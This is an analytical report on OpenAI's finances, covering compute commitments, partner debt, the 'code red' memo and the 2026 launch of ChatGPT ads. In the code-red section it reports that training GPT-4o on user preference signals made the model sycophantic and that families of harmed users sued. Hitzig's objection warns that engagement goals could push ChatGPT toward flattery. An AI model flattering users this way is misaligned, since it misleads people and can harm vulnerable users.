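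Tunguz roughly estimates that OpenAI's payments to all seven suppliers will grow from $14 billion in 2026 to $50 billion in 2027, $112 billion in 2028, $173 billion in 2029 and $295 billion in 2030. The remaining $500 billion, more than two-fifths of the total, would be due after 2030. Tunguz gives these numbers an error margin of 30 to 50 percent. The 2026 estimate is far below Brockman's, probably in part because Tunguz's tally leaves out OpenAI's older contracts with Microsoft.

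Even with the later start in Tunguz's schedule, OpenAI would owe its suppliers $295 billion in 2030, when it expected revenue of about $200 billion. The ratio of payments to revenue would fall from nine to about one and a half, but OpenAI would still lose money before paying any staff. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) argues that the company's valuation depends on a single assumption, that it will stop burning cash before its infrastructure obligations peak.

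In January 2026, OpenAI had about a year before the Oracle contract began and several years before payments under it would peak. Ad revenue could therefore start small and still help pay the later bills if it grew quickly enough.

### The suppliers' debt

OpenAI's partners have borrowed heavily to build the data centers. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* put the amount at about $96 billion. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI’s partners are carrying $96 billion in debt*, gives the breakdown:

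- SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed $30 billion.
- Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, and Crusoe, a data-center company, had taken out $28 billion in loans.
- Banks were discussing another $38 billion for Oracle and the data-center builder Vantage.

Only $58 billion of this debt existed at the time. Lenders committed the other $38 billion in January 2026, in what IFR calls the largest project finance loan in history.

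OpenAI planned for its partners to take out the loans, and it pays them for computing power once the data centers are running. A senior executive described the strategy as a question of how OpenAI could "leverage other people's balance sheets", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). OpenAI still bears some of the cost of borrowing, because the partners have to recover their interest payments from customers.

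Lenders were already nervous by late 2025. A credit default swap insures an investor against a company failing to repay its debts. From late September to November, the yearly cost of this insurance for Oracle's debt rose from about 0.4 percent of the amount insured to about 1 percent. For CoreWeave, a much smaller company, it rose from about 3.6 to 6.4 percent. OpenAI is an important reason for the increases, but it can't be the only one, because both firms have other customers. OpenAI's contract makes up almost half of Oracle's backlog of signed business, which stood at $664 billion on August 31, 2026.

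This debt makes it harder for OpenAI to use the flexibility Friar described. IFR notes that suppliers may find it hard to accept later or smaller payments, because their own investors have criticized them for taking such risks on one customer. Some of Oracle's bondholders have sued it, but Oracle has kept building. It spent $55.7 billion on equipment and construction in its 2026 fiscal year and plans to spend up to $95 billion in the next. In November 2026 it said it had secured all the money for its current round of investment, including the work for OpenAI, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

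OpenAI may soon bear more of the cost itself. Dina reports that it now plans to borrow in the debt markets, where loans will be expensive because it has no credit rating from the major agencies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reports that in November 2026 it also promised to pay the full electricity costs of future American campuses that it "owns and operates". If OpenAI builds many of these, it will be moving away from its approach of "partnering rather than owning".

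### The "backstop" dispute

On November 5, 2025, Friar suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for financing AI infrastructure. A backstop is a guarantee that the government will repay lenders if the borrower can't. Lenders then charge less interest because taxpayers bear the risk.

Friar quickly walked the remark back, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI* (Bort, 2025). In a post the next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centers. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) also quotes his statement that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. In the same post, Altman said the $1.4 trillion would be spread over eight years and, to explain how OpenAI would pay, predicted revenue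 of "hundreds of billions" by 2030.

Altman was open to some public spending. He wrote that governments could build and own computing capacity for their own use. He also supported federal help for American chip factories if it went to the whole industry rather than one company, The Decoder reports.

Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and wrote to OpenAI that she was concerned the company was "laying the groundwork" for government guarantees. She cited a letter that OpenAI had sent to the White House nine days before Friar spoke. Altman's denial clearly covered guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers, but it did not rule out other government help, such as subsidies for chip factories, which could also lower OpenAI's costs.

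Nvidia may end up providing something similar. It has been negotiating to support a data-center lease, for as much as $250 billion, according to *OpenAI*, a page on Augment's website for investors. The money would cover construction and rent but not chips. If the support is a guarantee, Nvidia, which is OpenAI's largest chip supplier, would bear the risk that Friar had suggested giving to taxpayers.

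### The later totals

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. Fortune (2026) reported this figure alongside the earlier $1.4 trillion, which made it look as if OpenAI had cut its plans by more than half. Several other totals followed, but none measures the same thing over the same period as the $1.4 trillion.

| Date | Amount | What it includes | Period |
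|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Announced capacity, firm or not | Eight years, to about 2033 |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | Planned spending on compute | Through 2030 |
| February 2026 | $665 billion | Expected cost of training and running models | Through 2030 |
| March 2026 | about $665 billion | Purchase commitments, mostly compute | Length of the contracts |
| July 2026 | about $750 billion | Planned spending on compute | Through 2030 |
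| July 2026 | about $856 billion | Planned spending on compute and infrastructure | 2026 to 2030 |
| November 2026 | $730 billion | Signed contracts at their maximum value | Length of the contracts |

Much of the apparent cut in February came from counting fewer years. Fortune (2025) reports that HSBC's schedule of computing costs reached $792 billion by 2030 and $1.4 trillion by 2033. The $600 billion is about a quarter less than the $792 billion, so OpenAI had reduced its plans, but by much less than the headline drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion.

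In July 2026 OpenAI raised its reduced projection to about $750 billion because of new agreements with cloud providers. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* (2026) adds that this spending had caused tension between Altman and Friar. The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared the same month for a computing deal. Stan cautions that this figure includes "infrastructure" as well as compute, so part of the rise since February may be a change of definition. The figure still exceeds HSBC's $792 billion.

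The Decoder and The Next Web both reported a figure of $665 billion, but they described it differently. The Decoder's, from February, is a forecast of OpenAI's spending on models through 2030, and The Next Web's is the amount OpenAI had promised suppliers by March 31. If both are right, OpenAI had promised suppliers about as much as it expected to spend on models over that period. It would still have some room to adjust, because contracts like Oracle's run past 2030 and part of the promised money is due after that. The journalists may also have described a single number in two ways.

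In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt data-center campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus would have about five times OpenAI's total computing capacity in 2025. The July presentation may already include it.

The same presentation forecasts total revenue of about $840 billion through 2030, according to 金融界's *OpenAI预计未来五年将烧掉近2800亿美元现金 收入将增长10倍* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI therefore expects to spend slightly more on compute and infrastructure than its total revenue over the five years, even if annual revenue grows tenfold as planned. Almost all of the $278 billion it expects to burn would go to other costs, such as staff and marketing.

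## The "code red" memo of December 2025

On Monday, December 1, 2025, Altman told employees in a memo that he was declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI would delay other work, including its plans for ads, a new business that could have helped pay for its data-center commitments. Altman had put those commitments at $1.4 trillion less than five weeks earlier.

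Outsiders know the memo from short passages that The Information and the *Wall Street Journal* quoted. Altman wanted to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization, and the range of questions it could handle, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, which relies on the *Journal*. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans*, which relies on The Information, adds image generation. To free up staff, Altman put off work on:

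- advertising
- AI agents for shopping and health
- Pulse, a personal assistant

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) notes that Altman was delaying these projects, not canceling them. He encouraged employees to move temporarily to other teams, and the people responsible for improving ChatGPT were to hold a daily call.

Altman also wrote that his first priority for improving the chatbot was "better use of user signals", according to a *Journal* article reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). ChatGPT sometimes shows people two answers and asks which they prefer, and OpenAI can train its models to give more answers of the preferred kind. This method had helped make an earlier model, GPT-4o, very popular, and the number of daily users had jumped. It had also helped make the model sycophantic, so that it flattered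 people and agreed with them too readily. Families of users who became delusional or died by suicide had sued OpenAI, and the company had since changed its training to limit the influence of user feedback. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals had shown little improvement on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning, so Altman was apparently trying to make ChatGPT more appealing rather than more intelligent.

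### Yellow, orange and red

OpenAI has three levels of internal alarm, yellow, orange and red, according to PPC Land, a news site about advertising. The company declared at least two code oranges in 2025, one in the spring over GPT-4o's sycophancy and another in October over growth. Executives wanted 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI was therefore already worried about ChatGPT's growth before Google released Gemini 3 in November.

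A code red is also less exceptional than it sounds. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said in an interview that OpenAI had declared one earlier in 2025 over the Chinese company DeepSeek. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, described code reds as a way to get staff to concentrate on one topic. They had usually lasted six to eight weeks, and Altman planned eight for this one.

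### Google's challenge

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and added it to its search engine the same day. The model ranked above OpenAI's on LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In his memo, Altman named LM Arena's ranking as one that OpenAI should lead.

Gemini 3 may have particularly alarmed OpenAI because Google credited part of the model's improvement to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many researchers thought that companies had already got most of what they could from this stage. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports rumors that many of OpenAI's own large pretraining runs that year had failed to produce better models. A few weeks of work on ChatGPT's speed and personality could not fix a pretraining problem. Altman partly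 confirmed the problem in 2026, when he told *Time* that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026).

Google's Gemini app was also gaining users quickly, growing from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October. This growth came entirely before Gemini 3, and much of it followed the August release of Nano Banana, a popular image generator. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Its lead was larger than a direct comparison of these figures would show, because monthly counts include people who open an app only once in the month.

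The evidence that ChatGPT itself was in trouble is weaker. Kahn and colleagues cite estimates from Similarweb, which measures internet traffic, that visits to ChatGPT's website fell from about 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November. But November is a day shorter, and the daily average was roughly 195 million visits in both months. Visits to Gemini's site grew 14 percent in November, to 1.35 billion, still less than a quarter of ChatGPT's total. Other Similarweb figures showed ChatGPT's daily visits falling from 203 million to 191 million after Gemini 3 came out, though People Matters, a business publication, cautions that the Thanksgiving holiday may have contributed.

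OpenAI's internal figures probably gave Altman a better reason to worry. In February 2026 he told employees that ChatGPT was "back to" growing by more than 10 percent a month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports* (2026), so growth must have been slower at some point before. ChatGPT was probably still gaining users in late 2025, but too slowly for a company whose forecasts depended on rapid growth.

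Google could also afford a long contest more easily than OpenAI. PPC Land notes that OpenAI had to raise money almost constantly, while Google could pay for its AI from revenue, which comes mostly from advertising, especially in search. Gemini did not need to make money soon, and a former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that Google might make it entirely free, which could destroy OpenAI's subscription business. Google also had nine products with more than a billion users each, and it could use them to introduce people to Gemini at little cost.

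Google was vulnerable too, because people who asked a chatbot might stop using the search engine that funded its other businesses. Google had declared its own code red in December 2022 for this reason. But three years later it still had its search revenue, and OpenAI had no comparable business to fund it.

### The earlier memo about "rough" vibes

Altman's warnings of "temporary economic headwinds" and "rough" vibes come from an earlier memo, though many articles on the code red quote them. *OpenAI CEO Warns of 'Headwinds' From Resurgent Google* (Palazzolo, 2025) reported both phrases in The Information on November 20, eleven days before the code red. Kahn and colleagues, however, place the "rough" vibes in the December memo and say that it also prepared staff for economic headwinds.

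The date of the earlier memo is less certain. Goldman puts it in the last week of November, which is impossible because The Information had already reported it. The Daily Upside, a financial newsletter, dates it to November. Palazzolo, who broke the story, wrote in November that Altman had sent it "last month", which means October. An October date fits the contents, since Altman was responding to what OpenAI's researchers had heard about Google's new AI, apparently before its release.

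The mistake makes the code red look more like a response to financial trouble than the evidence supports. In the passages the press quoted from the December memo, Altman wrote about ChatGPT's quality and didn't mention money. The correct order of events also shows that he delayed the ads at least eleven days, and probably more than a month, after he began to expect Google to hurt OpenAI's business.

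### Why OpenAI put users before ads

OpenAI had good financial reasons to start selling ads soon. It expected to burn $17 billion in 2026, and about 95 percent of its users paid nothing. Kahn and colleagues describe advertising as a major source of the revenue OpenAI was counting on to break even by 2030. But ads can make a chatbot more annoying, and in December 2025 an annoyed user could switch to Gemini for free. MacRumors warned that ads could drive people to other chatbots.

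Each free user cost OpenAI about $5 a year in computing, so losing some would have saved money at first. But it would also have left OpenAI with fewer potential subscribers and fewer people to see ads. Investors also cared about ChatGPT's popularity. Goldman reports that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, and a shrinking user base would have made that much harder.

By delaying ads, Altman put off a small source of money to protect two much larger ones, ChatGPT's existing revenue and funding from investors. By a rough calculation, eight weeks of ads would have brought in about $150 million at the pace the ad business reached in August 2026, and much less at the start. OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion of revenue from ChatGPT in 2025, so losing just 2 percent of that would have cost it more over a year. Losing a small part of the $100 billion it planned to raise from investors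 would have cost it more still.

According to the article that Low reproduces, Friar, the finance chief, was among the executives who wanted OpenAI to put more resources into ChatGPT. Many researchers preferred to work on more advanced AI that did less to improve the ordinary chatbot. The article also warns that if rivals kept taking market share, OpenAI might be unable to pay for its computing contracts. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the two approaches conflicted. If Friar favored the improvements to ChatGPT, the code red probably made financial sense as well as defending the product.

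### Ads return before the code red ends

OpenAI planned to end the code red in late January 2026, after releasing two rounds of improvements. It lasted until March.

| Date | Time since the memo | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Second week of December | about 10 days | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |
| December 16 | 15 days | New image generator |
| January 16 | 46 days | OpenAI announces that it will test ads |
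| January 26 | 56 days | The planned eight weeks end |
| February 9 | 70 days | First ads appear |
| Early March | about 95 days | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 and ends the code red |

GPT-5.2 put OpenAI back in first place on many tests. Executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it, according to the *Journal*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the model had been in development for months and that the code red wasn't the reason for releasing it that week. The new image generator was OpenAI's answer to Nano Banana and produced pictures up to four times as fast as before, Windows Central reports.

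In the second week of December, Altman told CNBC that Google's Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared and that he expected OpenAI to exit the code red by January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has gone 'code red' multiple times* reports that he conceded the model had exposed some weaknesses in OpenAI's products.

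The second big release came late. In an interview recorded on February 6, Simo said that OpenAI hoped to end the code red soon with a new model (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*). The first ads appeared three days later. The Mainstream's *OpenAI ends ‘code red’ focus on ChatGPT* reports that the code red ended only after the release of GPT-5.4 in early March. It says the code red had lasted nearly four months, although it was just over three counting from December 1.

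Reports on the code red don't directly explain why the ads returned so soon, but they suggest possible reasons. OpenAI had never meant the pause to be long, and it had already done much of the preparation, since it had been testing several kinds of ads before the memo. By mid-December Altman thought Google had done less damage than he expected, so ads must have seemed less risky. The code red also applied only to the teams working on ChatGPT and related research, Simo said, so people elsewhere in the company may have been able to keep preparing the ads.

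A recovery in ChatGPT's growth may also have helped. Altman told staff in early February, after the ad announcement, that ChatGPT was growing 10 percent a month, but he could have seen signs of the recovery in January. TechDefused's *OpenAI pitches investors on ChatGPT rebound* points out that OpenAI was trying to complete a funding round of up to $100 billion at the time, so his figure deserves some caution. If he meant weekly users, that rate didn't last. It would have taken ChatGPT from about 900 million users to well over 2 billion by December 2026, and the actual number was 1.2 billion.

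*Altman Tells Staff ChatGPT Growth is Back Above 10%* (Aimuengheuwa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini, ChatGPT's main rival, had more than 750 million monthly users by the end of 2025. Gemini was adding users more slowly than in the summer, but it was still growing when OpenAI started showing ads.

### Did finances come second?

One could take the memo as evidence that money was a secondary concern for OpenAI, since Altman chose a better chatbot over new revenue. Debra Aho Williamson, an advertising analyst quoted by PPC Land, thought the pause showed that OpenAI saw its best short-term opportunities in "consumer usage, product quality and retention". The memo is also good evidence that OpenAI did not urgently need cash from ads. With about $40 billion in the bank at the end of the year, it could easily wait a few months for a business that would start small.

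But a company that cared only about money might well have made the same choice, because waiting cost OpenAI little and losing users could have cost it a great deal. We therefore can't tell from the memo whether Altman was protecting ChatGPT for its own sake or for the revenue and investment it brought in.

The delay was also too short to reveal much about OpenAI's priorities. Its length is unclear because OpenAI had never announced a launch date for ads. The first ads appeared two weeks after the planned end of the code red, so the pause lasted roughly as long as Altman had intended.

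OpenAI's decision not to extend the pause is more informative. When the code red ran late, the company could have held back the ads until it ended and lost only about another month of very small ad revenue, but it went ahead. This suggests that OpenAI was keen to start the ad business, though Altman may have decided by then that a limited test would drive few people away.

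## The January 2026 announcement of ads and the reasons given

By early 2025, OpenAI planned to start earning money from ChatGPT's free users in 2026. On January 16, 2026, it announced that it would do so by showing them ads. Altman had postponed ads about six weeks earlier, and less than two years before the announcement he had called them a "last resort".

### From "last resort" to a revenue forecast

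Altman made that remark at Harvard in May 2024. He said that he hated ads, that they "somewhat fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service, and that he found the mix of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) dates the remark to October 2024, but Josephy and Ravi's *‘That’s the Miracle’* covered the event in Harvard's student newspaper at the start of May.

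Friar was more open to the idea. In December 2024 she told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was considering ads, but then said in a statement that it had "no active plans to pursue advertising" (TheWrap's *OpenAI Considers Ads, Wants to Be ‘Thoughtful’ About Serving Them*).

OpenAI's forecasts from early 2025 nevertheless counted on money from free users. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* reports that this income was forecast to start in 2026 and reach $25 billion in 2029, a fifth of all revenue. MarTech's *ChatGPT with ads* puts the amount for 2026 at $1 billion. OpenAI hadn't decided whether to sell ads or take commissions on purchases.

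In March 2025, Altman preferred commissions to ads. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argued to him that a company serving billions of consumers has to sell ads. Altman replied, "I hope not," but added that he was "not opposed" (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). He suggested charging a fee of about 2 percent when someone buys a product they found with Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. Sellers wouldn't be able to pay for better placement. He said OpenAI ranked several ways of making money above ads.

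In May 2025 OpenAI hired Fidji Simo to run its products. As chief executive of Instacart, a grocery delivery company, she had overseen the development of its advertising business. Before that, according to Digiday, she was one of the main architects of the ads in Facebook's news feed. Her hiring alone is weak evidence that OpenAI planned to sell ads, because her job covered much more and the message to staff that OpenAI (2025) published about her appointment doesn't mention advertising. By September the evidence was better. Heath (2025), in *OpenAI is looking for an ads chief*, reported that Simo was meeting candidates, including former Facebook colleagues, to lead a team that would bring ads to ChatGPT.

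Meanwhile, Altman was changing his mind in public. In mid-2025 he said altering ChatGPT's answers for whoever paid most would be a "trust-destroying moment", but ads outside the answer, in a sidebar or footer, might be acceptable (Barchart). Later that year he said he loved Instagram's ads because they had shown him things he would never have found. He thought there was probably "some cool ad product" that would benefit ChatGPT's users too, but didn't yet know what it was (Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot*).

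On November 29, 2025, two days before the code red, Tibor Blaho posted code from a test version of ChatGPT's Android app. The code mentioned an "ads feature" and a "search ads carousel", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ads Push Signals a Major Shift*. Android Authority cautioned that it had not verified the code. It was probably genuine, since SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to start testing ChatGPT ads across free, Go tiers* (2026) describes the format that OpenAI previewed in January as a carousel of products.

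The announcement was a planned step. OpenAI had a revenue target about a year earlier and was looking for someone to lead the ad business four months before the announcement. But expected losses may have shaped the plan. In September 2025, when OpenAI added about $80 billion to its cash-burn forecast, it also raised its long-term forecast of income from free users and new products.

| Revenue from new products and free users, $ billion | Early 2025 forecast | September 2025 forecast |
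|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 | 2 |
| 2027 | 8 | 10 |
| 2028 | 10 | 20 |
| 2029 | 25 | 35 |
| 2030 | – | 60 |

For 2026 through 2029, the total rose from $47 billion to $67 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* adds that OpenAI expected about $110 billion from free users between 2026 and 2030, roughly a fifth of its forecast revenue for those years. The two revisions show that by the autumn OpenAI's plan to become profitable depended on substantial revenue from free users. They don't prove that rising costs led OpenAI to seek more revenue from those users, because it had also become more optimistic about subscriptions.

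### What OpenAI announced

Simo set out the plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI would test ads in the United States with logged-in adults on the Free and Go tiers. A labeled ad would appear below an answer, clearly separated from it, when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. In one example, someone asks for Mexican dinner party recipes and sees an ad for hot sauce. Users could dismiss an ad or find out why they were seeing it.

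People who had told OpenAI they were under 18 would see no ads, nor would those whom OpenAI predicted to be minors. OpenAI would also keep ads away from conversations about sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Simo listed five principles:

- Mission alignment: OpenAI pursues advertising to support its mission and make AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: Ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.
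- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: Users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid tier.
- Long-term value: OpenAI doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience before revenue.

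Some of these promises are narrower than they may sound. Advertisers can't read conversations, but OpenAI uses those conversations to choose ads. When the test began in February, OpenAI said it matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers received only totals, such as the number of views or clicks.

The promise of independent answers applies to ChatGPT's own answers. Another of Simo's examples shows a conversation about Santa Fe followed by an ad for holiday cottages, with a button to chat with the rental company. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, pointed out in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that the advertiser could presumably influence the answers in that second chat as much as it liked.

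The promise to put trust before revenue is the most ambitious of the five and the hardest to check, because OpenAI didn't say how it would measure trust or who would decide when trust and revenue conflicted.

### Free, $8 and $20

OpenAI launched its Go plan in the United States on the day it announced the ads. It had first tried the plan in India in August 2025, at 399 rupees a month, and had since extended it to 171 countries. American subscribers get ten times as many messages as free users, plus more image creation and file uploads. SiliconANGLE reported that Go ran on GPT-5.2 Instant, a lighter model than those in the more expensive plans, and lacked the Sora video generator and the Codex programming agent. Willison found OpenAI's price list less clear, because it listed some access to the stronger GPT-5.2 Thinking for every plan without stating the limits.

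People in the United States previously had to pay at least $20 a month for more than the free version. Many would pay something but not that much, and OpenAI can now charge them $8 for Go. But some people already paying $20 for Plus may switch to Go. Each one who does costs OpenAI $12 a month in subscription revenue, so it needs three new Go subscribers to make up for every two who switch. Go's weaker features and its ads discourage Plus subscribers from switching.

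OpenAI probably shows ads to Go subscribers, who already pay $8 a month, so that the cheapest ad-free subscription costs $20 a month. If Go had no ads, anyone who only wanted to get rid of them could do so for $8. The ads in Go add little revenue unless its subscribers are worth far more to advertisers than free users are. OpenAI had originally projected average revenue of only $2 per free user in 2026, while a Go subscription brings in $96 a year.

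Free users and Go subscribers see ads, though Go subscribers also pay a subscription fee. Plus subscribers pay a fee and see no ads. Free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages.

### What the first advertisers paid

OpenAI asked selected advertisers to commit about $200,000 each, with offers ranging from $100,000 to $250,000, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT $200K minimums for ad beta signals OpenAI’s push to monetize scale*. Advertisers paid about $60 per thousand views, whether or not anyone clicked. The first campaigns were to run from early February through March, mainly for retailers, streaming companies and internet services.

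The Keyword's *OpenAI sets early ChatGPT ad pricing at about $60 CPM* compares OpenAI's price of about $60 per thousand views with $10 to $20 for typical ads from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Information likened OpenAI's price to that of ads during live National Football League games. Advertisers also couldn't track whether people who saw an ad went on to buy something. PPC Land describes the high minimum as a deliberate way to limit the pilot to large companies that could afford to experiment.

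At $60 per thousand views, OpenAI earns 6 cents each time an ad is shown. The average free user cost OpenAI about $5 in inference in 2025, so around 83 ads a year, or one every four or five days, would cover that cost. According to Fortune (2026), the *Financial Times* reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI expected "low billions" of dollars from ads in 2026. Earning $2 billion would take about 33 billion views. In July 2025, people were already sending ChatGPT about that many messages every two weeks, at 2.5 billion a day (PPC Land, 2026).

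OpenAI therefore had enough traffic for the forecast to be plausible. It was less clear whether OpenAI could find enough advertisers at that price, or show that many ads while limiting the test to American adults on two tiers.

### OpenAI's three explanations

In the announcement, Simo justified the ads mainly as a way to let more people use ChatGPT "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". She also wrote that OpenAI's subscription and business sales were "already strong" and that the company wanted "a diverse revenue model". She didn't mention losses or the cost of computing.

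Access is a benefit, but OpenAI had offered a free ChatGPT without ads for three years, with subscribers and investors covering the cost. Simo didn't say what would happen to the free tier if OpenAI decided against ads. Her claim about usage limits is easier to support, since free users who turn off ads get fewer messages.

Two days later, Friar published her essay, in which she argued that revenue and computing power grow together and gave figures for three years. The last row of the table shows the ratio of the two.

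| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, gigawatts | 0.2 | 0.6 | about 1.9 |
| Annualized revenue, $ billion | 2 | 6 | more than 20 |
| Revenue per gigawatt, $ billion | 10 | 10 | about 10.5 |

Friar described a cycle in which computing power leads to better models, better models attract more users, users bring in revenue, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute". She wrote that OpenAI would have grown faster with more computing power. She defended advertising by arguing that people who are close to a decision benefit from seeing relevant options, as long as OpenAI labels them clearly.

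The figures fit Friar's argument, but they would also fit the opposite one, that higher revenue allowed OpenAI to buy more computing power. ChatGPT's popularity could also have raised both. Friar has some evidence for her view, because OpenAI had to buy extra capacity at short notice in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* notes that OpenAI was in a huge funding round at the time and had to convince investors that its business model would work.

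Her figures also leave out costs. OpenAI's contract with Oracle works out to about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, while OpenAI earned about $10.5 billion in revenue per gigawatt in 2025. If new capacity costs that much, OpenAI will lose money on it unless it earns more per gigawatt, and ads are one way to do that.

On January 21, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Friar combined the two arguments. She said OpenAI had to "create a strong business model" to bring AI to more people, because its mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026)).

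OpenAI gave its most direct explanation on February 9, when the ads started. It wrote that keeping Free and Go fast and reliable "requires significant infrastructure and ongoing investment" and that "ads help fund that work". It also mentioned improving the intelligence of the models these users get, so the work included more than answering questions.

The three explanations are compatible, since a dollar of ad revenue that pays for free answers leaves another dollar for training, but they imply very different revenue needs. Answering free users cost around $4 billion in 2025, so "low billions" of ad revenue could cover a large part of it. The same revenue would cover only a small part of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on computing power in 2026.

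### Costs and a stock listing

Journalists put more weight on OpenAI's finances. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the ads as part of an effort to diversify revenue before a possible stock listing and to offset costs. SiliconANGLE wrote that ads might bring profitability closer and increase investor interest in the listing. At the time, observers expected OpenAI to sell at least $60 billion of shares at a valuation of $1 trillion.

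OpenAI's own texts don't mention a listing, but it is a plausible reason for the ads. Investors value a fast-growing company largely on what they expect it to earn later. A small ad business with hundreds of millions of potential viewers could raise those expectations long before it earned much. OpenAI had also told investors that free users would bring in $110 billion over five years, and starting the ads would be a first step toward showing this was realistic.

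Digiday argued that advertising now looked "exactly like" the last resort Altman had once called it, since OpenAI expected to burn $17 billion in 2026. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, linked Altman's reversal to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion. But in early 2025, when OpenAI expected to burn only about $8 billion in 2026, it was already planning to earn money from free users. With about $40 billion in cash, OpenAI wasn't down to its last resort, though it may have had good reason to start a business that would take years to grow.

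Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab DeepMind, said he was "a little bit surprised" that OpenAI had moved so fast (Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026)). "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue," he said in another interview, quoted by 9to5Google. He said that Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini app and warned that rushing them into AI assistants could damage users' trust. Hassabis was a competitor guessing at OpenAI's motives, and Google could wait because it was already earning $265 billion a year from advertising and showing ads in its search engine's AI summaries.

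### Hitzig's objection

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI for two years on model pricing and safety policies, resigned the day the ads started. She explained why in a *New York Times* essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

Hitzig doesn't think ads are unethical, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run. In the text that DT Next reprinted, she worries about what ads will do to OpenAI over time. People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. Ads based on those conversations could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She expects the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but thinks later ones might not, because OpenAI is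 building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules".

Hitzig's main example is Facebook. It once promised users control over their data and a vote on changes to its policies, then abolished the votes. Facebook also presented privacy changes as giving users more control, but the Federal Trade Commission found that they had made private information public. She blames gradual pressure from a business that earned more when people used the site more.

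She also suspected that OpenAI had already begun to weaken its principles, citing reports that it was trying to increase the number of daily users, probably by making ChatGPT more flattering. In late 2025, OpenAI did have a target of 5 percent more daily users. Simo's promise covers only time spent in ChatGPT, so OpenAI could pursue engagement this way without breaking the letter of the promise.

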